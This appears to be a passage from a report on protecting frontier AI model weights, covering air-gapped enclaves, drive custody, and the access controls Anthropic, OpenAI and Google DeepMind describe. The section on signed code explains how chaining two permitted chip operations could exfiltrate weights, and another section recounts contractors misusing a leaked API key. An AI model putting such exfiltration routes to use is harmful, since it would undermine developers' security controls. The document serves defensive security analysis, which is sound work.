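Each enclave must fit in one physical facility, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. Anything too large for the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that these restrictions may rule out training one model across several sites, but speculate that sites could exchange their adjustments once a day by drive. For split custody, the drives need as much care as the servers, because a drive with a full set of weights leaves the enclave with the developer's permission. If only the developer has the key to that drive, the developer can decrypt the weights without anyone else's approval.

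Requiring signed code does not stop an attacker from combining permitted operations. Suppose a chip accepts two signed operations, one that copies data between two areas of its memory and one that sends the contents of its output area to the host. An attacker who controls the host could tell the chip to copy the weights into the output area and then send them to the host.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. Firmware on the chip could accept operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Alternatively, the developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and check that none of them can leak data, alone or in combination. Enforcing an approved order would probably require the chip maker's help, while merging operations would mean more work for the developer's engineers. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either remedy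 is practical for training and interpretability research.

### What developers say about access to their weights

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called ASL-3, which include more than 100 security controls. Two people must authorise access to model weights, and preliminary bandwidth limits restrict how quickly data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic expected to lower these limits over time until stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. In the accompanying report, Anthropic describes the aim as protection against non-state attackers.

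According to a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, a second employee must approve requests for access to weights, staff with privileged cloud access must log in again every hour, and technical controls stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. Anthropic also states in the report that ASL-3 is not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access.

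Anthropic has considered two further steps towards denying its own staff access to the raw weights. Its *Previous goals* (2026) lists both among candidate security projects from February 2026. One was a study of whether the company could use confidential computing throughout a model's research and development. The other was a pilot in which everyone, including researchers and the people training models, would work through interfaces and never touch the raw weights. In April, Anthropic chose two other projects: a prototype of an extremely secure research environment, and a way to check that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights.

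In May, Anthropic (2026) said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built test environments to measure the loss of productivity, but had done little on physical security. It planned to put inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future", and set a target of July 2027 for a broad round of further security improvements.

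An incident in 2026 shows why working through interfaces would help. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's programming interface. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. The contractors could send prompts to the models, which is bad enough, but they could not copy the weights, and nobody took any.

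OpenAI said in 2024 that several people must approve access to the storage that holds its research models' weights. Its 2025 system card for GPT-5 lists access controls, limits on outbound traffic and monitoring among the company's protections. OpenAI has also called for GPUs that keep weights encrypted until use, so that only authorised parties' chips could decrypt them. But OpenAI would presumably be one of those parties. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels from RAND's scale, rising to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research.

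In the May 2025 talk, Thiergart gave a personal estimate, now more than a year old, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few of the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4. None of the three companies claims in these documents to have made itself unable to access its own weights. The approvals Anthropic describes all come from its own employees, so the company can still access the weights without an outside party.
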